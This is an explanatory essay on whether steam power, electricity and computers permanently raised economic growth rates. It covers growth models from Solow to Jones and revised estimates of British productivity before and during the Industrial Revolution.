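# Whether past general-purpose technologies produced lasting changes in the pace of economic change

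## What a lasting change in pace would look like

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions where it is used. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Each made the countries that adopted it richer. Economists and historians still argue about whether any of them also changed those countries' long-run growth rate, or whether output rose to a higher level and then grew at about the same rate as before.

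The long record gives some support to both views. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) uses a historical series in which income per person in Western Europe and the United States doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then rose more than twentyfold in the next two centuries. But US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of both electric power and the computer. People now use this history to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), with some expecting them to resemble those of electricity and others expecting a second Industrial Revolution.

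### Which technologies count

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology. Many sectors must use it as an input, it must have room for continuing technical improvement, and advances in it must make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. They called this last property innovational complementarity. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor, and semiconductors and computers; other economists often add the internal combustion engine.

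Steam shows how far a general-purpose technology can improve. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003), the Newcomen engines that preceded James Watt's engine burned about 30 lb of coal to do work that Watt's did with 12.5 lb. High-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5 lb, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2 lb. Electricity is the standard example of a technology that led to complementary inventions. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) describes how, once each machine in a factory had its own motor, engineers no longer had to arrange the machines around heavy overhead shafts. They could redesign the whole building as a single storey through which materials flowed in order.

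These complementary inventions are the main reason to suspect that such a technology might affect growth itself. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to invent machines that use motors. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's analysis, the result resembles increasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

Some historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book *Economic Transformations*, asked why its list included ships but not the screw, which goes into almost any mechanical device. Alexander Field has pointed out that the cotton gin had a single purpose but arguably affected productivity a great deal, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. David and Wright, who use the concept themselves, worried that lists of these technologies had grown too long to fit the historical record.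 Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that the category marks one end of a continuum, much as "monopoly" does, and that the felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify because it has close substitutes. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, likewise concede that most technologies meet the three criteria to some degree. Bekar and colleagues also insist on defining these technologies by how they work and spread rather than by later changes in national output, which is more useful for the question of pace. Lasers are used widely, from astronomy to hospitals and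 shops, yet their arrival had no obvious effect on aggregate growth. Reserving the label for technologies with a large and prolonged effect on the whole economy would partly assume the answer.

### Growth rates, doubling times and charts

A growth rate is the percentage by which income or output rises in a year. Because each year's growth builds on the last, small differences in the rate become large differences in income over time. *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988) gives the usual shortcut for estimating how long income takes to double, which is to divide 69 (about 100 times the natural logarithm of 2) by the yearly percentage rate. Calculated exactly, income doubles in about 139 years at 0.5% a year and about 35 years at 2%. Over a 70-year lifetime, incomes rise by about 42% at the slower rate and quadruple at the faster one.

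When income grows at a constant percentage rate, the amount added each year increases. At 2% a year, an income of $3,000 grows by $60 in the next year and an income of $50,000 grows by $1,000. Those are roughly the US incomes per person of 1870 and 2014, in 2009 dollars, so even at the same growth rate, a year now adds far more output per person than a year did in 1870. People who feel that the world changes more each year than it did for their great-grandparents may therefore be right about the amounts, even if growth has not accelerated in the economist's sense of a rising percentage rate. An economy that adds the same amount every year has a falling percentage rate. If income starts at 100 and rises by 2 each year, growth is 2% at first and 1% once income reaches 200.

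Economists usually plot income on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. The step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. On an ordinary chart, steady 2% growth seems to take off just before the chart ends, whatever year that is. On a logarithmic chart it is a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a change in slope.

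### Level effects and growth effects

Most of the argument depends on Lucas's distinction between level effects and growth effects. In an economy where output, capital and consumption each grow at a constant rate, a level effect raises or lowers their paths without changing their growth rates, while a growth effect changes the rates themselves.

Suppose a new technology raises output by 20% in all, and takes 40 years to spread through the economy. If it spreads evenly, the yearly gain is

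1.20^(1/40) − 1 ≈ 0.0046,

or about 0.46 percentage points a year. An economy that had been growing at 1% will grow at about 1.46% for forty years and then go back to 1%. Output remains 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, in every later year, which is a large benefit. The technology simply has nothing further to add to growth. Lucas's own example was the removal of an inefficiency that had cost an economy 5% of its output, a loss he described as enormous. Over ten years, removing it adds only half a percentage point a year, and then nothing. The growth rate of a whole economy, he remarked, is "not an easy thing to move around".

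A technology can take forty years to spread. During that time, historians cannot tell a level effect from a growth effect, because both produce the same growth figures.

Several level effects can also follow one another. If a new technology of the same size began to spread every 40 years, the extra 0.46 points would never go away, even though no single technology had changed the long-run rate. Growth works roughly this way in a model by Bekar and colleagues. It continues indefinitely, often without any visible surge, as long as new general-purpose technologies keep arriving, but it slows and eventually stops if the arrivals end, because the existing technologies run into diminishing returns. These results are simulations, not measurements of a real economy, and the slowdown follows from the diminishing returns built into the model. Still, they show why steady growth is weak evidence that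 a technology had no effect, since the technology may have prevented a decline.

### Four possible outcomes

Industrialisation could have changed the path of income in four ways. In the table below, income starts at 100 in an economy that had been growing at 0.5% a year. The growth rates are invented for illustration and apply to four successive 50-year periods.

| Outcome | Yearly growth in each 50-year period | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 150 | Year 200 |
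|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 128 | 165 | 211 | 271 |
| Higher level, old growth rate | 1.5%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 211 | 270 | 347 | 445 |
| One lasting step up in the rate | 1.5%, 1.5%, 1.5%, 1.5% | 211 | 443 | 933 | 1,964 |
| A rate that keeps rising | 1.5%, 2%, 2.5%, 3% | 211 | 567 | 1,948 | 8,538 |
| A faster rate that later fades | 1.5%, 1.5%, 1%, 0.5% | 211 | 443 | 729 | 935 |

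On a logarithmic chart, a rise to a higher level followed by a return to the old growth rate appears as two parallel lines joined by a steeper stretch. A lasting increase in the growth rate appears as a straight line that bends once and then continues at a steeper slope. If the growth rate keeps rising, the line keeps curving upward, and the doubling time in this example falls from about 47 years to about 23. If the growth rate rises but later fades, the line climbs steeply for generations and then flattens.

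All four changed economies have the same income in year 50, so an observer then could not tell which path an economy was on, however good the statistics. After a century, the economy whose growth rate rises permanently and the one whose higher rate later fades are still identical. They take another fifty years to separate, and even then a sceptic could blame the slowdown on wars or bad policy.

The line between a level effect and a fading rate is also less sharp than the table makes it look. If growth falls all the way back to 0.5%, the fading path is, in the very long run, an unusually large level effect. The practical difference is that a level effect speeds up growth only until one technology has finished spreading, while a fading rate can keep growth faster through several technologies and five or six generations. In practice, a claim that growth changed "permanently" can mean only that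 it has not yet returned to its old rate.

### What to measure, and where

Income per person is the broadest measure, but it also rises when people work longer hours or a larger share of them have jobs, which may have nothing to do with technology. Labour productivity, output per hour worked or per worker, comes closer to measuring technology's effect, but it also rises when employers give each worker more equipment of a familiar kind.

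Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Economists generally calculate its growth as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour).

For instance, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that output in the US private business sector grew 2.6% in 2025 while combined inputs grew 1.7%, so total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.8% (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

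TFP is a rough measure of technology and efficiency, and it can err in either direction. It is calculated as a remainder, so it includes everything the other terms leave out, such as changes in how well an economy allocates its workers and capital. Jones recalls an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance". TFP can also understate the contribution of a new technology. When a mill owner buys a steam engine, the calculation counts the engine as capital, so part of steam's contribution appears under investment. A technology can therefore raise labour productivity by more than it raises TFP, and two studies that use different measures may disagree without either being wrong.

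The choice of country matters just as much. According to World Bank figures quoted by Lucas, income per person grew by 7.0% a year in South Korea and 7.1% in Japan between 1960 and 1980, against 2.3% in the United States. A poorer country can grow this fast by adopting methods already in use elsewhere, which economists call catch-up growth. Even a large acceleration that lasts for decades therefore doesn't show whether a new technology has raised the growth rate possible for the leading economy. It is better to look at growth in the frontier economy, the most productive of its time, because it can't grow by catching up. For most purposes, that means Britain until about 1900 and the United States since.

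### When the technologies arrived

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Steam did not match water as a source of power in the British economy until around 1830, the year the first major railway scheme, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened. Crafts dates the wide use of high-pressure engines later still. The engineer Arthur Woolf pioneered them early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, but they were not economical in textile mills until the boilers of the 1840s, and most of their development came after 1850.

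Electricity and computers are also hard to date to a single year. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, but Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant began operating, because by then electricity supplied about 1% of the power in the median manufacturing industry. They end the era around 1929, when adoption levelled off. The 1920s were the decisive decade in American factories. By David and Wright's account, electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Jovanovic and Rousseau use the same 1% rule to start the computer era in 1971, the year of Intel's 4004 microprocessor, although large mainframes had been in use since the early 1950s. Computer adoption was still rising when they wrote in 2005.

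Gains tend to arrive long after an invention, so a researcher who expected British growth to change in 1769, the year of Watt's steam engine patent, would be looking several decades too early. The eras of different technologies also overlap. Steam engines were still improving in the early twentieth century, when American factories had already begun to replace them with electric motors, and a national growth rate combines the effects of both.

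## What growth theory predicts about a new technology

Growth models predict different effects from a large invention mainly because they differ in where new technology comes from. In the model most textbooks start with, it comes from outside the economy. In later models, people produce it through research, and the predicted effect depends largely on whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find.

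### Solow, Romer, and Aghion and Howitt

Robert Solow's 1956 model makes output Y depend on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α).

The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly 0.3. People invest a fixed fraction of output, some capital wears out each year, and A grows at a rate set outside the model. Suppose a new source of power raises A once, by 20%. Output immediately rises by 20%. Because people keep investing the same fraction of a larger output, the capital stock then grows until it returns to its old proportion to output. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) shows that long-run output per worker is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so it ends up about 30% higher and then grows at the old rate.

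Any one-time invention, however large, therefore has only a level effect in Solow's model. Long-run growth would change only if the growth rate of A changed, and the model doesn't explain what determines that rate.

Paul Romer's 1990 model does try to explain it. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. Giving a million workers a computer takes a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once, in an example from Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Income per person then depends on the total stock of ideas, and researchers add to that stock. In Romer's version they invent new kinds of product. In the 1992 model of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt they invent better versions of existing products, which displace the old ones. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017),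 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, reduce both models to the same equation:

growth rate of A = δR,

where R is the number of researchers and δ is their efficiency. If ten thousand researchers produce 1% growth this year, they will produce 1% every year for ever, and twenty thousand would produce 2%.

A general-purpose technology could plausibly have a growth effect in this kind of model. The boost to research that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described amounts to a higher δ, which permanently raises the growth rate.

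### Jones's semi-endogenous model

The weak point is the assumption that a researcher adds the same percentage to productivity however advanced the technology already is. Charles Jones dropped it in 1995. Economists call the resulting model semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research inside the model but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The equation is

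dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ,

where dA/dt is the amount by which A rises each year. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that doubling their number may less than double the output of ideas. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, they make the next improvement easier; if it is negative, they make it harder. Setting both exponents to 1 gives the Romer-type equation again.

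To find the long-run growth rate when φ is below 1, divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^(1−φ).

This can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth rate of A = λn/(1−φ).

The long-run growth rate does not depend on δ, the efficiency of research. If φ is −1 and a new tool doubles δ, growth doubles at first. But each further percentage gain becomes harder as A rises, so growth gradually slows. It returns to its old rate once A² is twice what it would have been without the tool, which makes A higher by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

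The table shows the effect of this tool in both models, starting from growth of 1% a year, compounded continuously. Research effort is constant in the Romer-type model and grows just fast enough to sustain 1% growth in the semi-endogenous model.

| Years after the tool arrives | Romer-type: growth of A | Romer-type: A compared with old path | Semi-endogenous: growth of A | Semi-endogenous: A compared with old path |
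|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | same | 2.0% | same |
| 20 | 2.0% | +22% | 1.5% | +15% |
| 50 | 2.0% | +65% | 1.2% | +28% |
| 100 | 2.0% | +172% | 1.1% | +37% |
| Long run | 2.0% | no limit | 1.0% | +41% |

The two economies look much alike after 20 years and very different after a century.

A discovery that raises productivity without helping researchers does even less in the semi-endogenous model. If such a discovery raised A by 20%, the Romer-type economy would stay 20% above its old path. In the semi-endogenous model, with φ at −1 and 1% growth, the gain would shrink to about 10% after 35 years and 5% after 70, because the economy would have made some of its easier discoveries sooner. Philippon makes a related point about electricity by supposing that the productivity boom of the 1930s had happened in the 1910s. US TFP today would be 58% higher if growth is exponential, which Philippon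 finds implausible, and about 10% higher if each advance adds a fixed amount.

In Jones's model, a technology can raise the long-run growth rate only if it makes research effort grow faster year after year, or raises λ or φ. Otherwise its effect on growth is temporary, though it can last a very long time. Jones calculates that growth of 2% takes 14 years to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1% if 1−φ equals 3, and 203 years if 1−φ equals 0.2.

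Temporary effects may even account for most of modern growth. Jones attributes about 0.5 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in US income per person since the 1950s to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of people having jobs, 0.3 to better use of talent as discrimination declined, and 0.7 to a rising share of people doing research. All of these have limits, because people can't spend their whole lives at school and the share doing research can't exceed 100%. Population growth, the only source that could continue indefinitely, contributes the remaining 0.3 points. The calculation is rough, and Jones assumes the strength of the link between research effort and ideas instead of measuring it. But if it is approximately right, the steadiness of American growth doesn't show that 2% is the economy's long-run rate.

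### Evidence that research has become less productive

Romer-type models predict that, if research efficiency is constant, growth will rise in proportion to the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of US researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while TFP growth fell somewhat, so growth per researcher dropped by a factor of 41.

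Defenders of the Romer approach answered aggregate figures like these by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each one, and their productivity, might stay the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined individual products and firms. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35% or so a year from 1971, but by 2014 sustaining that growth took 18 times as much research effort. They also found declining research productivity in corn, soybeans and wheat, and in most of the publicly traded firms they studied. Cotton was a partial exception, with research productivity rising on one of two measures.

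These results favour a φ below 1. Assuming λ is 1, Jones puts φ at about −2 for the whole economy, so a tool that doubled research efficiency would raise A by only 26% in the long run. For semiconductors, φ is about 0.8, so the same doubling would eventually raise chip density 32-fold. Romer has come to accept the need for some kind of diminishing returns, and said in a 2018 interview that Jones was right about it.

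Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the conclusion depends on counting ideas in percentages. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold if an idea is defined as a given percentage increase in chip density, but rose about 64,000-fold if an idea is defined as a given number of added transistors. They also point out that the medical part of Bloom et al.'s study switches to counting years of life saved, which is not a percentage measure.

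Bloom and colleagues had already conceded that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They replied to the critics that ideas have no natural unit, and that if productivity grows only by constant amounts while research effort rises sharply, exponential growth must be getting harder. The objection therefore undermines the claim about ideas in the everyday sense much more than the claim about growth rates. Guzey and colleagues themselves say that the form of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth.

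Their criticism of TFP is stronger. Measured TFP in Italy has been flat since 1970 while income per person has doubled, and it is unlikely that Italian technology stood still. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of US firms' patents and finds that patents per unit of research input have been rising, while firms' average growth has declined after controlling for growth in their patents. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can patent smaller advances or patent more often for legal reasons. Still, the fall in growth per researcher may come partly from how firms turn inventions into output, or from research that mainly defends a firm's market position. The fall would still be evidence against the prediction that more research means permanently faster growth, but weaker evidence that past discoveries have used up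 the easy ones.

### Slow growth first, then fast

None of these models covers the decades in which a technology spreads in much detail. Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg built one that does, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In their model, a new general-purpose technology is of little use until people have developed enough complementary inputs, such as machines designed for electric motors. While people invest in these inputs, output and productivity grow slowly or decline. Once enough of them exist, producers switch to the new technology and growth picks up. The cycle starts again with the next general-purpose technology. In a follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of these cycles before a spell of sustained growth.

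A slowdown followed by a speedup can make a level effect look like a much bigger change. For example, a technology might raise output by 20% over 40 years in an economy that otherwise grows at 1% a year. If growth first slows to 0.5% for 20 years, it must average about 2.4% over the next 20 to reach the same final level. A historian who compared the two halves would see growth almost quintuple, even though it later returns to 1%.

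Jovanovic and Rousseau found some support for the model in the United States. Output per hour grew more slowly in both the electrical and computer eras than in the decades just before them. In the electrical era, its growth began to rise after about 1915, as power grids and smaller motors spread. But the slowdown of the computer era had begun more than a decade before 1971, the era's starting date, so something else must have caused at least the start of the slowdown.

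The theoretical case for a slowdown is not very secure either. Bekar and colleagues object that early models of general-purpose technologies let only one operate at a time and assume that everybody recognises its value as soon as it arrives. In reality, steam and electricity overlapped, and people often couldn't tell what a new technology would become. Some later models still produce a painful transition. In *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth* (Petsas 2003), for example, consumption per person falls while industries adopt the technology. Other later models produce no slowdown, so a slowdown isn't a reliable sign that a major technology has arrived.

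### Escape from a Malthusian economy

In the models so far, income per person was already growing when the new technology arrived. For most of history it hardly grew. Economists often explain this with a Malthusian model, in which land is fixed, so wages fall as population rises, and people have more surviving children when wages are high. Suppose landowners receive a third of income and better ploughs raise output by 20%. At first, income per person rises by 20%. Population then grows until it is about 73% larger and income per person is back where it started. In this model, the technology permanently increases population but has no lasting effect on even the level of income per person.

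Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) describes one way a new technology can permanently raise the growth rate of income per person. Their economy has two methods of production, one that needs land and one that needs only labour and capital, such as factory production. Both improve at constant rates. At first the land-free method is too unproductive for anyone to use, but it eventually becomes profitable. As workers and capital move into it, population growth reduces income per person less than before. Growth in income per person rises from roughly zero to a positive rate and stays there, even though neither method has started improving faster.

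In this model, a technology could permanently change the pace of growth by removing a constraint. Coal-fired steam power is an obvious candidate, since coal replaced wood and animal feed, which took up land. But the model rests on an awkward assumption that the factory method improves steadily for centuries while nobody is using it, and Hansen and Prescott don't explain how.

In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), Oded Galor and David Weil model technological progress as a result of population size and education. A larger population generates ideas faster, and faster technical change makes education more valuable. For a long time, progress is so slow that parents gain little by educating their children, and higher output mostly leads to a larger population. But as the population slowly grows, progress speeds up. Once it is fast enough, parents begin to have fewer children and educate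 them more. Education then speeds up progress further, population growth slows, and the gains raise income per person.

In both models, growth changes permanently when a slow build-up crosses a threshold, not because of any single invention. An economy makes this shift away from depending mainly on land only once, and the leading economies had already made it by the time electricity and computers arrived. A model that explains why industrialisation raised the growth rate therefore gives no reason to expect the same from later technologies.

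### A new method of invention

Joel Mokyr explains continued growth differently in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) and other books. Earlier societies also made important inventions, but artisans often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, and improvement tended to stall. In eighteenth-century Europe, scientific societies, journals and encyclopaedias brought natural philosophers and craftsmen into closer contact. Inventors who understood the principles behind a technique could correct its faults, adapt it to other uses and avoid dead ends. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, similarly concludes that the essence of the first Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than rapid productivity growth at the time, and that this new method raised technological progress in the long run.

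In Jones's equation, the new methods could have affected growth in several ways. If they simply made inventors more efficient, they raised δ and produced a level effect, perhaps over generations. If better understanding made each discovery more useful to the next, φ rose, and so did the long-run growth rate. The new methods could also have led societies to put a growing share of people into research, which would raise growth until that share stopped increasing. Only a higher φ (or λ) would raise growth permanently without research effort growing any faster.

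Without figures for research effort in 1700, nobody can directly compare φ before and after industrialisation. The decline that Bloom and colleagues measured suggests that φ was well below 1 in the twentieth century, but it could have been even lower before industrialisation. Indirect evidence would support the thesis if it showed that improvement continued for decades in many unrelated industries, and that it came earliest where inventors first had useful scientific knowledge. The thesis would be weaker if inventors with no connection to science did just as well, or if cheap coal, larger markets and a growing number of inventors could explain the acceleration by themselves.

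The timing of growth can't by itself test the thesis, because the thesis allows for a long delay. Slow growth during early industrialisation is consistent with it, and so is almost any later acceleration, whatever the cause. Crafts extends the argument to AI, which might be the basis of another industrial revolution if it makes research and development more productive. In Jones's model, a one-time rise in that productivity would speed up growth temporarily, possibly for decades, without changing the long-run rate.

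## Britain's incomes and productivity before and during industrialisation

To test these theories on Britain, the first industrial economy, economists need to know how fast it grew before, during and after industrialisation. No British government compiled national accounts until the twentieth century, so historians estimate earlier output from farm accounts, manorial records, wage books and parish registers. Since the 1980s, they have mostly lowered their estimates of growth during the decades of the famous inventions and raised them for the centuries before.

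### Rebuilding output, wages and population

In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011) built up their estimate of output one product at a time. For wheat, they multiplied the area sown by the average yield per acre, using farm accounts and probate inventories (lists of a dead person's possessions), and subtracted the grain kept for seed. For oats, they also subtracted what working animals ate. For milk, they multiplied the number of cows by the share giving milk and the yield per cow. For industry, they used data on physical quantities where these existed, and counted new book titles to measure printing. The estimates for services are the weakest. For example, they assumed that domestic service grew in line with population, which rules out any change in its output per person.

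The economic historian Gregory Clark compiled the day wages of English building workers from the thirteenth century onwards and adjusted them for prices. Population estimates from 1540 onwards are based on parish registers. For earlier centuries, Clark used manorial records and tithing pennies, small payments that villagers owed. These sources show whether particular villages were growing or shrinking, but not England's total population.

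### The Crafts-Harley revision

For a long time, historians relied on an index of industrial output that Walther Hoffmann published in 1955. Hoffmann had data for industries making up only 56% of industrial output, and scaled them up to represent the whole. This roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which grew far faster than other industries. For example, if cotton makes up 10% of industry and grows at 6% a year while everything else grows at 1%, industry as a whole grows at 1.5%. Giving cotton a weight of 20% raises the estimate to 2%.

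Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, weighted cotton and iron correctly and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Because slower growth led to the same nineteenth-century output, industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as historians had thought. Crafts independently reached a similar conclusion and also lowered the estimates for services. Crafts and Harley (1992) defended the result in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, and the later series by Broadberry and colleagues is broadly consistent with it.

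Estimates of productivity growth were revised even more. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares growth accounts from the early 1980s with accounts based on newer data. For the first three decades of the nineteenth century, the newer accounts lower estimated output growth from 2.7% to 1.6% a year, and total factor productivity (TFP) growth from 1.3% to 0.19%. In the older accounts, productivity growth jumped as factories spread, but in the newer ones it rose slowly and unevenly, and did not reach 1% a year until after 1856.

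A few industries can change dramatically while national growth stays slow. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers (Crafts 2020, *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*), and steam added almost nothing to national productivity before 1830.

### Slow growth or none before 1700

Historians also disagree about how fast incomes grew before industrialisation. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimate in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015) that income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. This is growth of about 0.16% a year, slightly less than the 0.20% in their earlier working papers. Their *English Economic Growth* reports that growth came in episodes and was strongest during the Black Death crisis of the fourteenth century and again in the later seventeenth century. The first episode can be explained without better technology,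 because the plague left survivors with more land each.

Clark's figures are much bleaker. Clark estimated TFP from the prices of inputs, reasoning that if wages, rents and returns on capital all rise relative to the price of output, the economy must be getting more from its inputs. In the resulting series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. It swung widely in between, and Clark called the swings "quite inexplicable" unless they were measurement error.

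At least some of them were errors. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) points out that a mistake in Clark's 2010 series, which Clark later corrected, produced a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Medieval rents are another weak point, because landlords and tenants had complicated feudal obligations to each other. The paper notes that rents between 1250 and 1500 fall by 32% in Clark's 2010 data but rise by 45% in the 2016 data. Clark's result is also hard to reconcile with economic historian Robert Allen's estimate that TFP in English farming rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850.

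The output and wage records may differ partly because the working year grew longer. A labourer on an unchanged daily wage who works 300 days instead of 250 earns and produces more in a year. Broadberry and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their output series grows while day wages stagnate. They also doubt that the sharp rise and fall of late medieval day wages was typical.

### Productivity as shifts in the demand for labour

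Bouscasse and colleagues avoid medieval rents and work mainly from wages and population. In their simplest model, output Y depends on productivity A, a fixed amount of land Z and labour L:

Y = A Z^α L^(1−α).

Employers take on workers until one more would add no more to output than the wage. Each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last, so the wage W falls as the number of workers rises:

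W = (1−α) A (Z/L)^α.

Taking logarithms, with small letters for the logs and φ for a constant, gives

w = φ − αl + a.

This is a labour-demand curve, which is a downward-sloping straight line on a chart of log wages against log population. Changes in population move the economy along the line, while changes in productivity shift the line.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate the slope using the Black Death of 1348, which killed about a third of the population for reasons unconnected with wages or technology. They divide the change in log wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in log population, and get an α of 0.70. They skip the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers, a law of 1351, was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They get very similar results when they estimate the slope from the whole run of data without relying on the plague.

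Productivity then follows from a = w + αl − φ. Suppose population rises by 50% over a century and real wages rise by 5%. With no change in productivity, wages would have fallen to 1.5^(−0.70), or about 75% of their old level. Since they reached 105%, productivity must have risen by a factor of

1.05 × 1.5^0.70 ≈ 1.39,

or about 3.4% a decade. Wages alone would have suggested growth of 0.5% a decade.

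In the last step, the researchers filtered out short-lived disturbances and estimated average growth in three periods. They estimated the first dividing date from the data, allowing any decade between 1550 and 1800, and set the second in advance at 1810 to mark the Industrial Revolution.

England's population halved between 1300 and 1450 and then recovered, while wages rose and then fell back. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much. After that, wages and population rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They estimate that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500.

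"Zero" here means between −1% and 1% a decade. Growth of 0.4% a decade, the rate that world population figures imply for 1200 to 1500, is well within that range and would have added about 15% over 350 years. The starting date is also uncertain. The simplest model gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680, though the evidence for 1600 is stronger in the fuller models.

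If the date is roughly right, sustained growth began more than a century before the first Newcomen engine, so steam can't have started it. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing, overseas trade, the Reformation and the decline of feudalism as possible causes. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, calls the timing puzzling because the cold decades of the Little Ice Age seem an odd time for farming to improve.

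### Land, coal and the break around 1810

The estimated acceleration in productivity growth after 1810 depends heavily on how the model treats land. The table gives average growth per decade in three versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, importance of land fixed | 0% | 3% | 16% |
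| Capital added, importance of land free to change after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

In the first two versions, growth increases about fivefold. In the third, which the researchers prefer, it increases two and a half times.

The importance of land is allowed to change because coal replaced energy sources that took up land. In 1560, draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied 88% of the energy used in England and Wales. By 1850, total energy use was 28 times as large and coal supplied 92% of it.

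Bouscasse and colleagues infer from rents how much less important land became to production. England's population and capital stock grew enormously after 1760. If land had remained as important as before, competition for it should have driven rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. The researchers conclude that the elasticity of output with respect to land (the percentage by which output rises when land increases by 1%) fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 in 1860.

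This makes the labour-demand curve flatter, so population growth pushes wages down less and it takes less productivity growth to explain why they rose. In the version with capital, the slope is α/(1−β), where β is the elasticity for capital. With their estimates, the slope was 0.54/0.77 = 0.70 before industrialisation and 0.29/0.65, or about 0.45, in 1860. In the worked example, a slope of 0.45 would reduce the century's estimated productivity growth from 39% to 26%.

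Output growth accelerated in every version, and Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether the change is called "productivity growth" or "structural change" depends on how detailed the model is. But in their preferred version, growth accelerated largely because land constrained production less, as in Hansen and Prescott's theory, and only partly because productivity was improving faster. The benefit may last, because population growth no longer cancels as much of each later improvement.

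The same reasoning casts some doubt on the estimate for the seventeenth century. The model holds the importance of land constant until 1760, when the data on capital begin. But coal's share of energy had already risen from 11% in 1560 to 50% in 1700, long before steam engines burned much of it. If land mattered less by then, some of the estimated productivity growth of 2% a decade after 1600 also came from land becoming less of a constraint.

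### Why wages stagnated

Between 1730 and 1800, the real wages of English building labourers fell slightly even though productivity was growing. In other wage series, the stagnation continues a few decades into the nineteenth century. Allen named this stagnation Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who blamed industrialists for growing rich while their workers lived in misery.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the slow growth of wages despite rising productivity mainly to population, which grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. While land was still important, population growth lowered wages about as fast as rising productivity raised them. Crafts estimates that if the economy had still worked as it did in earlier times, the faster population growth after 1770 would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but they actually rose by 11.6%.

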